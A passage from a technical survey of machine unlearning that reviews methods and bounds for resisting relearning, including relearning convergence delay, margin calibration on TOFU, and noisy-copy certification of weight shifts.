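The distance between the two runs also counts against the allowance. The theorem as stated permits another shift of length η after the transfer, but the new weights could then be 2η from the tested ones. In the example above, the developer would then need the 97.7th percentile instead of the 84th.

### Making relearning slower

Other researchers try to make relearning take more training. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train the unlearned model on the forget set again and record how far its error is above the lowest possible value after each step. The sum of these differences is the relearning convergence delay. If the excess error starts at 4 and halves at each step, the delay is 8, compared with about 5.3 if it falls by three quarters at each step.

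For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, they prove that the delay is at most

κ × (current loss on the forget set − lowest possible loss),

where κ is the condition number, the highest curvature of the loss divided by the lowest. Their method therefore tries to raise both factors. At each step, it raises the loss on the forget set, lowers the loss on the retain set, shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise to them. Tran and Woo report strong resistance to relearning and good performance on retained data in both image classification and image generation.

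The theorem does not guarantee this resistance, because it gives only an upper limit on the relearning delay, and a developer needs a lower limit. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, so κ is 100. If all the error lies in the direction of high curvature, a single step of the size used in the theorem removes it, although the bound allows a delay 100 times as long. A badly damaged model can also have a long delay because its initial error is high, so developers need to compare the delay with that of a retrained reference and set a separate minimum for utility.

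### Margin calibration

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace relearning to answers that unlearning has only partly suppressed. They measure the margin of the correct token at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. The margin is the correct token's log-probability minus that of the most probable wrong token. If an unlearned model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong token 40%, the margin is ln(0.25), or about −1.4. If a retrained reference model gives them 1% and 40%, its margin is about −3.7, so the unlearned model's margin is 2.3 higher.

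In tests of fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of model, the margin stayed above the reference's in 41 of 42 cases. The one exception was a model that had lost its general abilities. Losses such as NPO stop lowering a token's probability once it is low, while the retain loss keeps raising the probability of related tokens, so the two balance too early.

Margin calibration is a short extra training stage that adds the loss

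(1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κ(m − m_ref))),

where m is the model's margin, m_ref is the reference's, and κ is now a sharpness setting, fixed at 5. The push depends on how far the margin is above the reference, however improbable the correct token already is. It is at almost full strength one unit above the reference and nearly zero one unit below. A second term limits output drift on general instructions.

To test margin calibration, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20 deleted TOFU questions and measured overlap on the other deleted ones. Calibration lowered this overlap for all fourteen unlearning methods, from an average of 0.41 to 0.18, but average utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. (The paper's main table gives the earlier utility as 0.44, but that figure came from a different evaluation program.) With RMU, overlap fell to 0.03 and utility to zero, so that model had forgotten nearly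 everything. General knowledge held up better. On the two larger models, MMLU scores stayed within three points of their earlier values for eleven of the fourteen methods.

The improvement may also go beyond the forgetting that a relative ceiling requires. The retrained model had an overlap of 0.39 in the section on orthogonal projection, which suggests that part of the 0.41 is guessing. The right comparison would be a retrained model fine-tuned on the same 20 questions. In the smallest model, margin calibration left the average margin 30.8 units below the reference's, so low that an outsider could often recognise the deleted material by how strongly the model avoids it.

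A developer without a retrained reference model can use the original model's margins as the target instead. With that target, overlap after relearning was only about 0.02 higher, but average utility fell further, to 0.07.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning goes

Yin and colleagues also bound how much the margin can rise if someone trains the model further. After N steps of length at most s, the rise is at most about

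N(Gs + ½Ls²),

where G limits how fast the margin can change and L how fast that rate can change. If the margin starts 30 units below the reference's, G is 50, s is 0.01 and L is small, each step can raise it by 0.5, so the guarantee lasts for 60 steps. This is the G × D bound from the first section, applied to future training instead of past rounds, and it has the same weakness, since G is unknown for a large network. In the tests, the bound was ten to a hundred times larger than the actual rise, so a certificate based on it would expire long before the material came back.

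The bound for noisy copies covers even less. Zhang and colleagues tested how far the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-18, must move before a deleted class returns. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a total shift of 0.4 restored most of the accuracy. For whole classes, unlearning by fine-tuning on retained data was more durable, and the model stayed close to the retrained reference after the same shift.

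ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a shift of 0.4 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 0.00012. The 99.87th percentile covers a shift of 3σ, so covering 0.4 would require a σ of 0.13 for every weight. That is larger than most of the weights, so the noisy copies would be useless models, and their low scores would not be evidence of forgetting. With a σ of 0.001, the certified shift is only 0.003. Certifying a shift of many more σ is impractical, because 5σ already requires about ten million noisy copies.

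Ordinary training exceeds these distances almost immediately. AdamW can change each weight by about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step can move ResNet-18's weights a distance of 0.03, ten times the certified shift in the gentler example. Twelve steps in the same direction would move them 0.4, and ten passes through CIFAR-10's training images in batches of 128 take about 3,900 steps. In a model with six billion weights, one step at the lowest learning rate in the table for Yi-6B can move the weights 0.23.

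For now, a developer therefore has to test relearning by training copies of each release further. Suitable data includes retained examples, related public text and, if outsiders may have it, part of the forget set. The ceiling should apply to the highest score reached during this training, because longer training does not always recover more. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, recovery of deleted book titles became less successful after about 40 steps, so testing only at the end of a long run would have underestimated the risk.
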